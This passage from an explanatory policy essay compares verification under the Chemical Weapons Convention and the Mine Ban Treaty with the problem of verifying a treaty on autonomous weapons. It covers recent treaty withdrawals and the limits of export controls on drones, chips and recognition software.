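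Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, states declare their stocks and factories, and a permanent organisation in The Hague inspects them. In 2023 its inspectors finished verifying the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents. The system is weaker against deliberate cheating. Syria joined in 2013, but the organisation's investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin in 2017. They could do so partly because sarin leaves chemical traces, whereas an autonomous attack may leave the same crater as a piloted one. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of another, but none did in the convention's first 25 years.

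The landmine treaty has no permanent inspection body. Its members report each year on their stocks and clearance work, and must punish violations under national law. Campaigners publish their own annual survey, which Gubrud and Altmann describe as the treaty's de facto verification system. These measures, together with the stigma attached to mines, were enough for members to destroy tens of millions of them.

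The Mine Ban Treaty did not keep some countries from leaving once they felt threatened. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced in 2025 that they would withdraw because of the danger from Russia, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Ukraine, which could not complete a withdrawal while at war, declared in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty does not provide for suspension.

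Better inspections would not have prevented any of these decisions, because the governments left openly. Similarly, sealed records could reassure states that their rivals were complying with a treaty on autonomous weapons, but could not stop a frightened government from leaving it. The formal withdrawals at least gave other countries six months' warning, but a government could switch on a drone's search mode secretly. A treaty would therefore need both a notice period and a way to detect cheating.

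### Export controls

States can also restrict the sale of autonomous weapons without a treaty that bans them. The Arms Trade Treaty forbids its members to approve an export if they know the buyer would use the arms for attacks on civilians or other war crimes. Forty-two countries coordinate their controls on arms and sensitive technology through the Wassenaar Arrangement, but its lists are not legally binding and each government makes its own licensing decisions.

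Export controls are most useful against buyers that cannot build the weapons themselves. The ICRC warns that armed groups could acquire or modify autonomous weapons that target people, and that police forces might use them where human rights law permits force only as a last resort. A government can refuse to license a complete munition like Harpy for such a buyer, or approve only a version without a search mode, though the buyer might be able to add one later.

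Components are harder to control because most have civilian uses. The small computers that recognise objects for a drone can do the same for a factory robot or security camera. The United States has restricted exports of computer chips to Russia since 2022, yet Ukrainian investigators found an Nvidia minicomputer in the wreckage from Zaporizhzhia. Controls may still raise prices and limit supply, which matters to an army that wants thousands of drones a month. They do much less to stop the spread of recognition software, which anyone can copy and some developers publish freely.

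Export controls cannot restrain countries that make their own autonomous weapons, including the United States, Russia, China, Israel and Türkiye. But exporters now have more influence over foreign customers after the sale, because drones need frequent software updates to cope with new jamming. A government that learned of attacks on ambulances could stop those updates until the buyer had investigated.
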